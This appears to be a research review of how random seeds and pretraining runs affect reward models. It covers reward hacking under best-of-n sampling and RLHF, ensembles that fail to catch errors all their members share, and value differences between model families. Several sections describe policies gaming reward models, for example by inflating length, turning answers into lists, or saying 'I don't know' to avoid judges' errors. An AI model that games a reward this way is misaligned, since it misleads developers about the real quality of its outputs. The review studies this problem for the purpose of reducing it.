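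The safety gap is about 2.6 standard deviations, but no member of a group of five can be that far from the group's own mean. Seed 42 therefore cannot have been one of the five seeds under the same settings, and the gap may be partly due to some other difference between the two experiments.

The seed mattered most for Ties, whose questions have several equally correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well, a reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong must exceed the spread among the correct answers. Bradley-Terry training provides little direct information about that spread, because every training pair has a winner. This may be why runs differ so much on Ties, though Ties also has only 102 prompts, so a few of them can shift the score.

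The same base model was much less sensitive to the seed when the researchers trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The standard deviation of its average score on four other tests was 0.3 points across seeds and 0.4 points with the seed fixed, so changing the seed added no detectable variation. Unlike reward model training, DPO needs no new reward head with random initial weights. But the tests were also different, so the comparison cannot show that the head caused the difference in sensitivity.

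Malik and colleagues trained about 120 reward models with 8 billion parameters to study the benchmark. For each combination of base model and data, they report the best result across settings and seeds, but they don't report the spread between seeds. Their list of models used for RLHF includes two pairs that match in base model, data, learning rate and number of passes through the data. If the models in each pair differ only in seed, the seed changed the overall score by about one point or less, in line with the standard deviation of 1.1 points in the table.

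These later results can be compared with the accuracy figures for T5 but not with its agreement rates, because none of them shows how often two of the 8-billion-parameter models chose different responses to the same prompt.

### The pretraining seed compared with the fine-tuning seed

Choosing from 16 responses magnifies small differences in scores, so the gap between 56.7% and 40.0% agreement on the best of 16 is hard to compare with the much smaller gaps for BERT classifiers, such as 1.5 points for BERT-large on the entailment task MNLI. The best-of-2 results are a fairer comparison, since each choice has only two possible answers.

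The next table converts them to disagreement rates. As in the BERT tables, the share due to pretraining is the extra disagreement between runs divided by the total disagreement between runs.

| Task and T5 size | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs | Share due to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, base | 9.6% | 18.9% | 49% |
| TL;DR, large | 11.4% | 22.0% | 48% |
| TL;DR, XL | 14.1% | 21.9% | 36% |
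| Helpfulness, base | 11.5% | 19.5% | 41% |
| Helpfulness, large | 12.6% | 19.0% | 34% |
| Helpfulness, XL | 14.0% | 18.8% | 26% |

Pretraining's share of the disagreement ranges from 26% to 49%, compared with 5% to 35% for the BERT classifiers. Pretraining seems to matter more for reward models, but the ranges overlap, and fine-tuning accounts for at least half of the disagreement in every row.

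The share was also smaller for larger models, as Zhong and colleagues found with BERT. The effect of the pretraining seed did not disappear with scale, as Eisenstein and colleagues stress, but it shrank relative to the effect of fine-tuning because larger models from the same pretraining run disagreed more with one another. Disagreement between pretraining runs hardly changed on Helpfulness and rose slightly on TL;DR. Three sizes up to 3 billion parameters are too few to predict the share for much larger models.

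### Distance from the training data

The share may be larger because reward models have to score text unlike their training data. The preferred and rejected replies in Helpfulness, for instance, came from a 52-billion-parameter model, but the reward models had to rank replies from the much smaller PaLM-2-XXS. Fine-tuning determines most of a model's answers on inputs that resemble the fine-tuning examples, as MNLI's test items do. On less familiar inputs, a model may depend more on what it learned in pretraining, which differs between pretraining runs.

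The same reasoning could apply to refusals. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, so they tend to differ from the requests in that training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* found that separate pretraining runs lead to different weaknesses.

This explanation is an inference, since none of these studies varied the distance from the training data and the pretraining seed together. Only some of their results support it.

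The best evidence for it is the fall in rank correlation during RLHF. Agreement fell most in the policies that were free to move furthest, and reward models from different pretraining runs agreed least. However, at least part of the fall could have come from the policy's summaries varying less in quality.

Best-of-n sampling gives less support to the distance explanation. If distance were the main cause, selecting more extreme responses should weaken the relationship between two models' scores. But as n rose from 2 to its maximum, the gain on reward models from other pretraining runs, as a percentage of the gain on the model that chose the responses, fell by at most 3.4 percentage points for any task and model size. This is a weak test, because best-of-n cannot move far from the original policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of that distance, is at most log n − (n −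 1)/n for best-of-n, or about 3.2 when n is 64. RLHF produced much larger values.

The BERT results point against the explanation, which requires the share of disagreement due to pretraining to rise with distance from the training data. Sellam and colleagues' classifiers disagreed more on the unfamiliar sentence pairs in HANS than on MNLI, but the share due to pretraining was the same.

Reward models can give similar scores to unfamiliar text because they share an error. On XSum/NLI, RLHF led to much shorter summaries with fewer numbers, and every reward model in the group pushed the policy in this direction. Combining models from different pretraining runs worked little better than combining models from one run. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the models rewarded the same simple strategy.

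Other differences between the studies could also explain the larger share. Each T5 run learned from a different sample of text, which may have made the pretrained models less alike than the BERT models. How much fine-tuning changes the model matters too, since pretraining accounted for much more of the variation in gender bias when Sellam and colleagues kept BERT's weights frozen. Task difficulty is a less likely cause. Accuracy on the preference tasks was only about 70%, which allows for a lot of disagreement, but the BERT-base classifiers disagreed even more on the small entailment dataset RTE, and pretraining accounted for only 5% of that disagreement.

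The 15 pretrained T5 models are public, so researchers could test the explanation by fine-tuning reward models on them again and measuring disagreement within and between pretraining runs. They would measure it on three sets of responses: held-out preference pairs, samples from the original policy, and samples from a policy after RLHF. If distance is the cause, the share of disagreement due to pretraining should rise from each set to the next.

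## Reward hacking when a system is optimised against one reward model

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward score by exploiting errors in the reward model instead of giving better responses. A reward model's errors do little harm while it only scores existing text. Once developers use its scores to choose responses or train a policy, users are more likely to see the responses it overrates. Reward models trained with different seeds overrate different responses, so some of the errors a policy exploits depend on the seed.

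### How best-of-n sampling favours errors

A reward model gives a response the score r = q + e, where q is the response's real quality and e is the model's error. Best-of-n sampling keeps the response with the highest r. A response can win because its quality is high or because its error is high, and winners tend to be above average on both. Even if the errors average zero over all responses, they average more than zero over the winners.

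If quality q and error e are independent and normally distributed, with variances V_q and V_e, error accounts on average for a share V_e/(V_q + V_e) of the winner's lead in score over a typical response. If V_q is 3 and V_e is 1, a quarter of that lead is error on average. The share doesn't depend on n, the number of responses sampled, so in this simple case quality keeps rising as n grows, though more slowly than the score.

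Quality can fall if the reward model's largest errors occur on rare responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 is useless but contains a phrase that earns it the top score. The chance of drawing at least one such response is 0.2% with 2 samples, 6% with 64, and more than 99% with 5,000. Picking the highest-scoring response from a few samples therefore usually selects a better one, while picking from 5,000 nearly always selects a useless one. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the score keeps rising after quality has started to fall.

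### How reinforcement learning amplifies errors

Reinforcement learning changes the policy. At each step, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely in the next step. If the reward model overrates a rare kind of response, training can make it common, and the policy then produces variations on it, some of which score even higher. Best-of-n sampling cannot build on an error like this because it always draws from the original policy.

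With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, training maximises

average reward − λ KL(π‖π₀),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the well-known exact solution:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/λ ).

An error of e therefore multiplies a response's probability by exp(e/λ), relative to that of a correctly scored response. For an error of half a point, the factor is 2.7 when λ is 0.5 and 148 when λ is 0.1. Real training only approximates this solution, but in the formula half a point of real quality has the same effect as half a point of error, so the penalty cannot separate the two.

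*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) tested the penalty using a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. For a given divergence from the starting policy, the penalty raised the score from the reward model used in training but did not measurably improve the gold score.

### How much of the gain depends on the seed

The best-of-64 scores from Eisenstein and colleagues in the previous section show how much of a reward model's apparent gain depends on its seed. When one of their largest TL;DR models chose a summary, it scored its choice 2.208 points above a random summary on average. That gain was 0.532 points (about 24%) smaller when models from other pretraining runs scored the same summaries, and still 0.250 points (about 11%) smaller when the second model shared the first one's pretraining. The 0.282-point difference reflects something that models from one pretraining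 run share, so a developer who checked the gain with a second model from the same pretraining run would find less than half of the 0.532-point drop.

Some of the missing 24% could be real quality that only the selecting model detected. This may happen with a particular model, but the effect should roughly cancel out across many selecting models, because a summary's quality does not depend on any model's seed.

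The other reward models are also imperfect. They learned from the same preference data and predict people's choices only about 71% of the time. If they all overrate the same summary, the remaining 1.676 points include that shared error as well as real quality. The 24% is therefore more likely to be a minimum for the exaggeration than a full estimate.

### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, so a response cannot win because of one model's error alone. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five models that either shared a pretraining run and differed in their fine-tuning seeds, or each came from a different pretraining run.

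A larger reward model, T5-XXL, served as the outside evaluator on TL;DR. The win rate is the share of prompts on which T5-XXL scored the chosen summary above one from the starting policy. The table shows the win rates for the best of 64 summaries, with each ensemble using its members' mean score.

| Size of each reward model | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
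| Base (220 million) | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Large (770 million) | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| XL (3 billion) | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

At the largest size, using five pretraining seeds reduced the share of lost comparisons from 14.7% to 10.0%. Five large models from different pretraining runs, with 3.9 billion parameters in total, did about as well as one XL model.

T5-XXL was trained on the same preference data as the smaller models, so it may share their errors and overestimate win rates. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the XL models with PaLM-2-Large, a general language model that was not trained on those data. PaLM-2-Large also rated the pretraining ensembles significantly higher on TL;DR. On Helpfulness, both kinds of ensemble beat single models, but the difference between the two kinds was not significant.

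The correlations between reward models can explain why pretraining seeds help more. If k members' scores have a correlation of c with one another, and an outside evaluator is equally correlated with each of them, averaging the members should multiply the gain on that evaluator by

1 / √( c + (1 − c)/k ).

For the XL models on TL;DR, c is about 0.89 within a pretraining run and 0.76 across runs. Five fine-tuning seeds should therefore increase the gain by about 5%, and five pretraining seeds by about 11%, or roughly 2.3 times as much before rounding. T5-XXL's average score rose by 0.110 points with the fine-tuning seeds and 0.246 with the pretraining seeds, a ratio of 2.2. Across all six combinations of task and size, the predicted ratios range from 1.8 to 4.1 and the observed ratios from 1.7 to 4.8. Each observed ratio is within a fifth of its prediction.

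The benefit of ensembles in best-of-n sampling is therefore about what we would expect if they only averaged out differences between seeds. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains in the reward model's score carry over to the true reward when the two are close enough, and derives how quickly averaging over training runs brings them closer. However, averaging cannot reduce errors that every run shares.

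### When stronger optimisation makes responses worse

Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than choosing the best of 64 responses does, and in some of Eisenstein and colleagues' runs the outside evaluator's score fell as optimisation strengthened. The table gives T5-XXL's average score for policies trained on Helpfulness. A lower λ weakens the penalty, which makes optimisation stronger. The ensembles again use the mean.

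| Reward model used in training | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One base model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five base models, fine-tuning seeds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five base models, pretraining seeds | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| One large model | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.51 |
| Five large models, fine-tuning seeds | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.20 |
| Five large models, pretraining seeds | 1.50 | 2.10 | 2.29 |

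At λ = 0.1, all six policies score about the same, so a developer who optimises gently gains little from an ensemble. At λ = 0.025, the policy trained against one base model scores far below the one trained against five pretraining seeds, though the five-seed policy also scores below its own peak.

Larger reward models delayed the fall in the score. When λ dropped from 0.025 to 0.01, the score fell only from 2.32 to 2.25 with a single XL model, and it kept rising with XL ensembles. On TL;DR, the score did not fall even with a single XL model.

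These scores may still be too favourable. When Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM-2-Large to judge the policies trained against XL reward models, they saw more reward hacking, and win rates fell as the policies moved away from their starting point.

### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found that policies trained on Helpfulness against large reward models wrote many of their answers as lists. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers are lists. The share rose to roughly 50% for policies trained against three of the five individual reward models, and also for the policy trained against the ensemble of all five, even though the ensemble's members came from different pretraining runs.

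A list can be a good answer, so the increase does not prove that quality fell. However, the preference data do not show a strong enough preference for lists to justify a sixfold increase.

On TL;DR, the summaries doubled in length under the ensemble, as did the amount of text they copied from the post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and ones that copied more. The reward models learned both preferences, and optimisation pushed length and copying far beyond anything in the preference data.

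Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show mathematically why an ensemble misses such errors. Suppose that model j's error on a response is c + uⱼ, where c is common to all J models and uⱼ is its own. If these parts are independent and every uⱼ has the same variance, then

variance of the ensemble's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,
expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

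Disagreement here means the variance of the models' scores for one response. Averaging shrinks the individual errors but not the common error, which has no effect on disagreement. The table applies the formulas to two invented ensembles of five models.

| Ensemble | Var(c) | Var(u) | Variance of the ensemble's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

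The models in ensemble A disagree only a tenth as much as those in ensemble B, but their average is much less accurate.

Analysing the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the reward models share. If a response's real quality were two points lower and every model's error two points higher, the scores would be the same. Afrin and Shihab conclude that finding a common error requires outside evidence or further assumptions. Human ratings or mathematics problems with known answers could provide such evidence.

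Optimisation makes agreement between reward models even less informative. An ensemble's average score is highest for responses that all its members rate highly, including those they all overrate. Averaging removes the errors of individual models, so the errors they share become the main ones left to exploit. When a policy has learned to produce a response by maximising the scores of several reward models, high scores from all of them are therefore not evidence that the response is good.

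### Using disagreement as a warning

Researchers had hoped to detect a reward model's errors by measuring disagreement between the models in an ensemble. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested this with models of 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model but differed in their final layer and training sample. Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and used its predictions as labels for the others, so that the correct answers would be known.

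The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36. Having people label the comparisons on which the ensemble disagreed most worked no better than having them label random ones. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they shared their pretraining. The later benefit from varying the pretraining seed supports this explanation, though the list-formatted answers show that separate pretraining is not enough.

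*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reached a much more optimistic conclusion in 2023. Besides the mean, it tried two cautious ways of combining five models:

- Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest of the five scores, so one model that does not overrate a response is enough to stop the policy exploiting it.
- Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of the variance of the five scores from their mean.

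The main experiments used reward models of 44 million parameters, trained on preferences from a gold model of 7 billion parameters. With 25% of the preference labels deliberately reversed, the mean led to overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling, but neither cautious rule did, even with 12,500 responses to choose from. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for leaving the starting policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

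Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and found more reward hacking, and that the mean usually did at least as well as the cautious rules. One likely reason for the different conclusions is that the earlier experiment treated the gold model as the truth, so it did not count errors that the small models shared with the gold model.

Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are versions of one formula. For k scores r₁ to r_k, the cautious reward is

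−β log( (1/k) Σᵢ exp(−rᵢ/β) ).

When β is very large, the formula gives the mean score. As β approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. In between, it gives approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the uncertainty-weighted rule. If four models score a response 3 and one scores it −2, the mean is 2, the lowest score is −2, and the formula with β = 1 gives about −0.4. But if all five score it 3, the result is 3 for every β, even if the response deserves a lower score.

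Hahami and colleagues stress that these rules work only if disagreement tracks the reward models' real uncertainty. Disagreement is also hard to measure with a small ensemble, because a variance estimated from five models is typically off by about 71%.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that training a policy too conservatively on existing data increases reward hacking when the policy later learns from its own responses. The paper's theoretical argument that this harm rises sharply depends on the harm following a particular power law.

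### Weight averaging and cheaper ensembles

Running five reward models takes about five times as much computation as running one. In 2024, Ramé and colleagues proposed averaging the models' weights instead of their scores, which produces a single reward model that takes no more computation to run than any of the originals. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) uses this method as a baseline and averages six models, as Ramé and colleagues recommended.

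Weight averaging produces one model that gives a single score, so developers can no longer measure disagreement, as Hahami and colleagues point out. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the work on weight averaging covered only models that share their pretraining. Separately pretrained networks can store the same feature in different places, so averaging their weights directly would usually produce a poor model. The method therefore cannot easily use differences in pretraining, the kind of variety that helped most in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

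Other researchers save computation by having several reward models share one network. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share everything except the final layer, and others whose members each add a small set of trained weights (known as LoRA). It reports that an earlier comparison found the LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking. This fits the pattern in Eisenstein and colleagues' results, since LoRA members can differ more from one another.

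### Ensembles in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly agrees that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes the remaining hacking mainly to ensemble members making similar errors. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) similarly concludes that weight averaging improves robustness but leaves exploitable blind spots.

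Afrin and Shihab compared rules for combining scores on 120 school mathematics problems with checkable answers. For each problem, five reward models chose from 32 answers written by a 360-million-parameter model. Using all five instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and reduced the exaggeration in the scores. But neither taking the lowest score nor penalising disagreement was clearly better than taking the mean. The test was small, and only 41% of the problems had any correct answer among the 32, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from either rule.

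In a separate test, four models were estimated to reduce error about as much as 1.5 independent ones would. This estimate may be too low, because the errors were measured against another learned model, and any noise in that model looks like an error shared by all four.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) gives an example of a shared error passing into a policy. Yue and Vance trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with language models judging the answers. An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" half a point. The judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Empire, so a policy could raise its score by saying "I don't know" to these questions.

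With a strict acceptance threshold, one judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about capitals of former states in Llama's training data. On questions outside the training data, Llama then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had previously named correctly. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent this, because judges from different laboratories were uncertain about the same answers. The vote rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the two policies trained with it stopped naming 85% and 95% of the capitals they had previously named correctly.

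Strictness explains part of the loss. When Yue and Vance used the answer key and added random rejections until the policies refused equally often overall, Llama still lost 50% of these capitals and Qwen 19%. To isolate the effect of the 12 answers, they set those verdicts by hand and left the other rejections unchanged. Llama refused 31% of the former-state capitals when they accepted all 12 answers, 85% when they rejected four, and 97% when they rejected all 12. So a shared error on four of 750 training questions was enough to make Llama refuse most of a category, and the change was not visible in overall accuracy or refusal rates.

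Some newer methods look for errors without relying on disagreement between reward models. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises responses whose internal features are far from those of the starting model's responses. This penalty can apply even when every reward model gives a response a high score, but it may also discourage unusual responses that are better.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) instead targets known errors. It tested five recent reward models for biases towards length, overconfidence and agreement with the user. Removing the corresponding directions from a model's internal representation reduced some biases, including the one towards length. Developers have to identify a bias before they can remove it this way.

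*Judging the Judges* (2026) trains a policy with several judges and discards responses on which they disagree. It cautions that this filter could exclude cases where one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the others miss. It also recommends auditing the trained policy separately for biases the judges share.

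## Value differences between base models

Reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma can have different preferences even when they are trained on the same human judgments. Part of the difference may come from how each company trained its base models, and this part would reappear if both companies retrained them with new random seeds. The rest may come from random variation in the training runs they released.

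Suppose a model's score on some test of values is μ + u, where μ is the average over all possible runs of its developer's training procedure and u is what one run adds by chance. The difference between models from developers A and B is then

(μ_A − μ_B) + (u_A − u_B).

The first bracket is the systematic difference. Comparing one model from each developer gives only the total. Developers seldom repeat a large pretraining run, so researchers have to estimate the second bracket indirectly.

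### Ranking words by reward

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten released reward models, six built on Llama 3 models and four on Gemma 2 models. They used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", relate to a person's own goals. Communion words, such as "love" and "family", relate to other people. The method has four steps:

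1. Ask a question that calls for a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"
2. Have the reward model score each word on the list as a reply.
3. Rank the words by score, and record the median rank of the agency words and of the communion words.
4. Repeat with 54 versions of the question, half of which ask for the worst thing instead of the best.

All the words answer the same prompt, so the free constant in reward scores cannot affect their ranking.

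When ranking answers to a question about the best thing, the Llama reward models placed agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models placed communion words higher. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.40 to 0.43. If the ranks were normally distributed, a random rank from the group with the higher average would be higher than one from the other group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap a great deal.

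Among the ten highest-scoring words in the whole vocabulary, communion words outnumbered agency words for both the Gemma and Llama reward models, but by less for Llama. The Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The differences reversed when the questions asked about the worst thing, as we would expect if the scores depended on what the words mean. A reward model that gave certain words high scores regardless of the question would have ranked them highly here too. A second word list, covering five moral concerns, gave less consistent results, and only the difference for words about care clearly reversed. Llama reward models ranked words about authority higher for both kinds of question, and Gemma reward models did the same with words about loyalty and sanctity.

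The sample has only ten reward models, and they are not independent because three developers made eight of them. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama model has more than 8 billion, so size could explain some of the difference. Christian and colleagues report several p-values below 0.001 from tests that shuffle the data. Shuffling whole models could not give a p-value below about 0.005, because there are only 210 ways to choose which four of the ten models to label Gemma. The tests must therefore have counted one model's results on different wordings of a question as separate evidence.

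Comparing a matched pair of models avoids some of these problems. In earlier work, Christian and a partly different team compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

### Training on identical preferences

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models, starting from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained both on the same preference pairs, with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and ranked the words again at each one.

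When the Gemma and Llama models were trained on about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between them was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four checkpoints, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. Each model moved towards the other. The Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for words such as "neighbors", while the Llama model raised its scores for "marriages" and "families".

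To test whether more data would close the gap, the researchers trained further models on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to shrink the gap substantially, and the source of the pairs made little difference. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion words even more than the Gemma model did, and its gap from the Llama model persisted at the largest amount of data.

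Two released reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. But their developers used a training method designed to preserve some of the starting model's behaviour, so the models are weak evidence about ordinary training.

The starting models had already been through Meta's and Google's post-training, which could have caused the gap. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma models gave to the same words before any instruction tuning. They found the same pattern, so at least some of the difference between the two was present after pretraining.

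These results don't show how much the gap would vary between runs, because the researchers fixed the random seeds for reproducibility and report one run for each combination of starting model and data. Another seed might have widened or narrowed the gap, or changed the point at which it shrank. Reward models trained with different seeds can differ noticeably in other respects, as the five 8-billion-parameter models in *ActiveUltraFeedback* did in their safety scores. Small differences between the points on this curve may therefore come only from the choice of seed.

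### Twenty-one pairs of language models

The best evidence that the difference is systematic comes from comparing many models in the two families. For each word, let p be the probability that a Gemma model gives it as the answer to the "greatest thing ever" question, and q the probability that a Llama model does. Christian and colleagues scored the word as

½(p + q)(log q − log p).

A positive score means that the Llama model favours the word more. The first factor stops very unlikely words from dominating. If a word's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6, its score is about 0.31. If a meaningless string rises from one in a billion to one in a million, the ratio is far larger, but the score is only about 0.000003.

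The study compared Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairs, and the gap generally grew with the size of either model.

The 21 pairs are not independent, because they involve only ten models, seven Llama and three sizes of Gemma 2. Three models picked at random from the ten would be the three most inclined towards "Love" once in 120 times. This is a fairer estimate than treating the pairs as 21 independent coin tosses, which would put the chance of "Freedom" winning every time at about one in two million. The comparison also uses one question and two words that earlier work had already singled out.

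Even so, this consistency is hard to explain by chance effects in a single training run. Models of different sizes usually need separate pretraining from new random weights, so a chance effect in one should not recur in the others. The argument is weaker if a developer made some models from others, for example by training a small model to imitate a large one, because the small model could reproduce the large one's chance effects.

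The model families therefore probably differ systematically on "Freedom" and "Love". The size of the difference in a typical reward model, after training on a given number of preferences, is much less certain, because the estimate depends on training runs that nobody repeated.

### Seeds and base models in one experiment

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* measures the effects of both seeds and base models. It studies cognitive biases, some of which, such as favouring one's own group, are close to values. The researchers fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They used three seeds for each combination, which produced 12 models.

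Each model was tested for 32 biases. To test anchoring, for example, a model is asked what share of a budget to allocate, with and without first being asked whether the share should be more than 74%. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no consistent bias.

Some of the scores depended heavily on the seed. The three T5 models trained on Flan all scored 51% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but their scores for in-group bias were −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67. The three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 scored 45% or 46% on MMLU, while their scores for status quo bias were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. A researcher with only one of these OLMo models could have reported a strong preference for either the status quo or change, depending on the model.

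The researchers asked whether models with the same base model had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is close to 0 when groups overlap. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base model, 0.028 by instruction data, and 0.014 at random. They concluded that pretraining mainly shapes the biases and that fine-tuning seeds add a little variation.

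The seed's importance looks different when models are compared on their individual scores. The table shows the average squared distance between two models, where the squared distance is the sum of the squared differences between their scores on the 32 biases.

| Models compared | Average squared distance |
|---|---|
| Same base model, same instruction data, different seeds | 1.19 |
| Same base model, different instruction data | 1.50 |
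| Different base models, same instruction data | 1.67 |

Changing the base model adds 0.48 to the distance that seeds alone produce, and changing the instruction data adds 0.30. The base model therefore matters more than the data on average, as the researchers say. But the squared distance between two models that differ only in their seeds is already about 70% of that between an OLMo model and a T5 model.

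Changing the instruction data added 0.54 with OLMo as the base model, about as much as changing the base model did, but only 0.07 with T5. All these figures are rough because each group had only three seeds.

The two results are compatible because averaging over seeds removes much of the noise but not the effect of the base model. If we average three seeds for each model, chance contributes about 0.40 to the squared distance, slightly less than the base model's 0.48. With one seed each, chance contributes more than twice as much as the base model. A comparison of two single fine-tuned models would therefore mostly measure chance on these tests, even though the base models really differ.

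The researchers did not repeat the pretraining, so the 0.48 could include chance differences between the two runs as well as systematic ones. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, size and training text, and the experiment cannot show which of these matters. The researchers found the same grouping by base model in six Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned, which makes the result less likely to be specific to OLMo and T5.

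### Agreement between released models

Other researchers worry that separately developed models agree too much. If all employers screened applications with similar models, they might all reject the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that systems built from the same data or models would be more likely to treat a given person the same way. In its experiments, sharing training data reliably had this effect, but sharing a pretrained model gave mixed results.

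Released models from different companies often make the same mistakes, as reward models in an ensemble do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On 14,042 four-option questions from the HELM leaderboard, pairs drawn from 71 models did so in 60% of these cases on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On 12,032 harder questions, most of them with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models did so in 42% of these cases, compared with 13% at random.

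When two models both got a question wrong, their accuracy was a better predictor of whether they gave the same wrong answer than whether they shared a developer. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model of the HELM results, two models from the same company agree on about 2 percentage points more of their shared errors. Two models from different companies agree on about 74% of their shared errors if both are one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and about 52% if both are one standard deviation below. This suggests that better models are becoming more alike in their mistakes, though the models in the study are now old.

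High agreement on errors still leaves room for predictive multiplicity. If two models have error rates e₁ and e₂, both are wrong on a share b of the questions, and they give the same answer on a share a of those, then

disagreement = e₁ + e₂ − b(1 + a).

Suppose two models are each wrong on 30% of questions and both wrong on 18%. If they give the same wrong answer on a third of their shared errors, they disagree on 36% of all questions. If they do so on 60%, they still disagree on about 31%.

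In another example, Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. The figure would have been about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random and 75% if they had all used the same model, so the models clearly agreed more than they would by chance, but not completely. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

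*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) also finds evidence between the extremes of monoculture and multiplicity. It tests 50 language models, including open models of 1 to 141 billion parameters and leading commercial ones, on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. It was rare for every model to reject the same person, but the models' predictions were more similar than those of independent models would be. Rewording the prompt also changed some of a single model's predictions.

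### What counts as too much agreement

A claim that models agree too much needs a baseline for how much independent models would agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that the choice of baseline can determine whether the claim holds.

The simplest baseline for agreement uses only accuracy, like the independent-error figures given earlier for fine-tuned classifiers. Two independent models with 75% accuracy should both be right or both be wrong on 62.5% of questions. But suppose half the questions are easy, with each model right 95% of the time, and half are hard, with each model right 55% of the time. Each model's accuracy is still 75%, but they match on 90.5% of the easy questions and 50.5% of the hard ones, or 70.5% overall. The extra 8 points come from the variation in difficulty, since the models' errors on any given question are still independent.

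Jo and colleagues allowed for this with item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. It estimates an ability θ for each model j, and a difficulty term d and a discrimination a for each question i. The discrimination measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The probability of a correct answer is

Pr(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. They applied this to the same two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Once they included difficulty, the excess agreement shrank considerably, and for some pairs it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

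This could mean that the models are nearly independent, or that the difficulty estimates hide flaws the models share. Researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in a group misses a question because of the same flaw in their training, researchers will mistake the effect of that flaw for the difficulty of the question.

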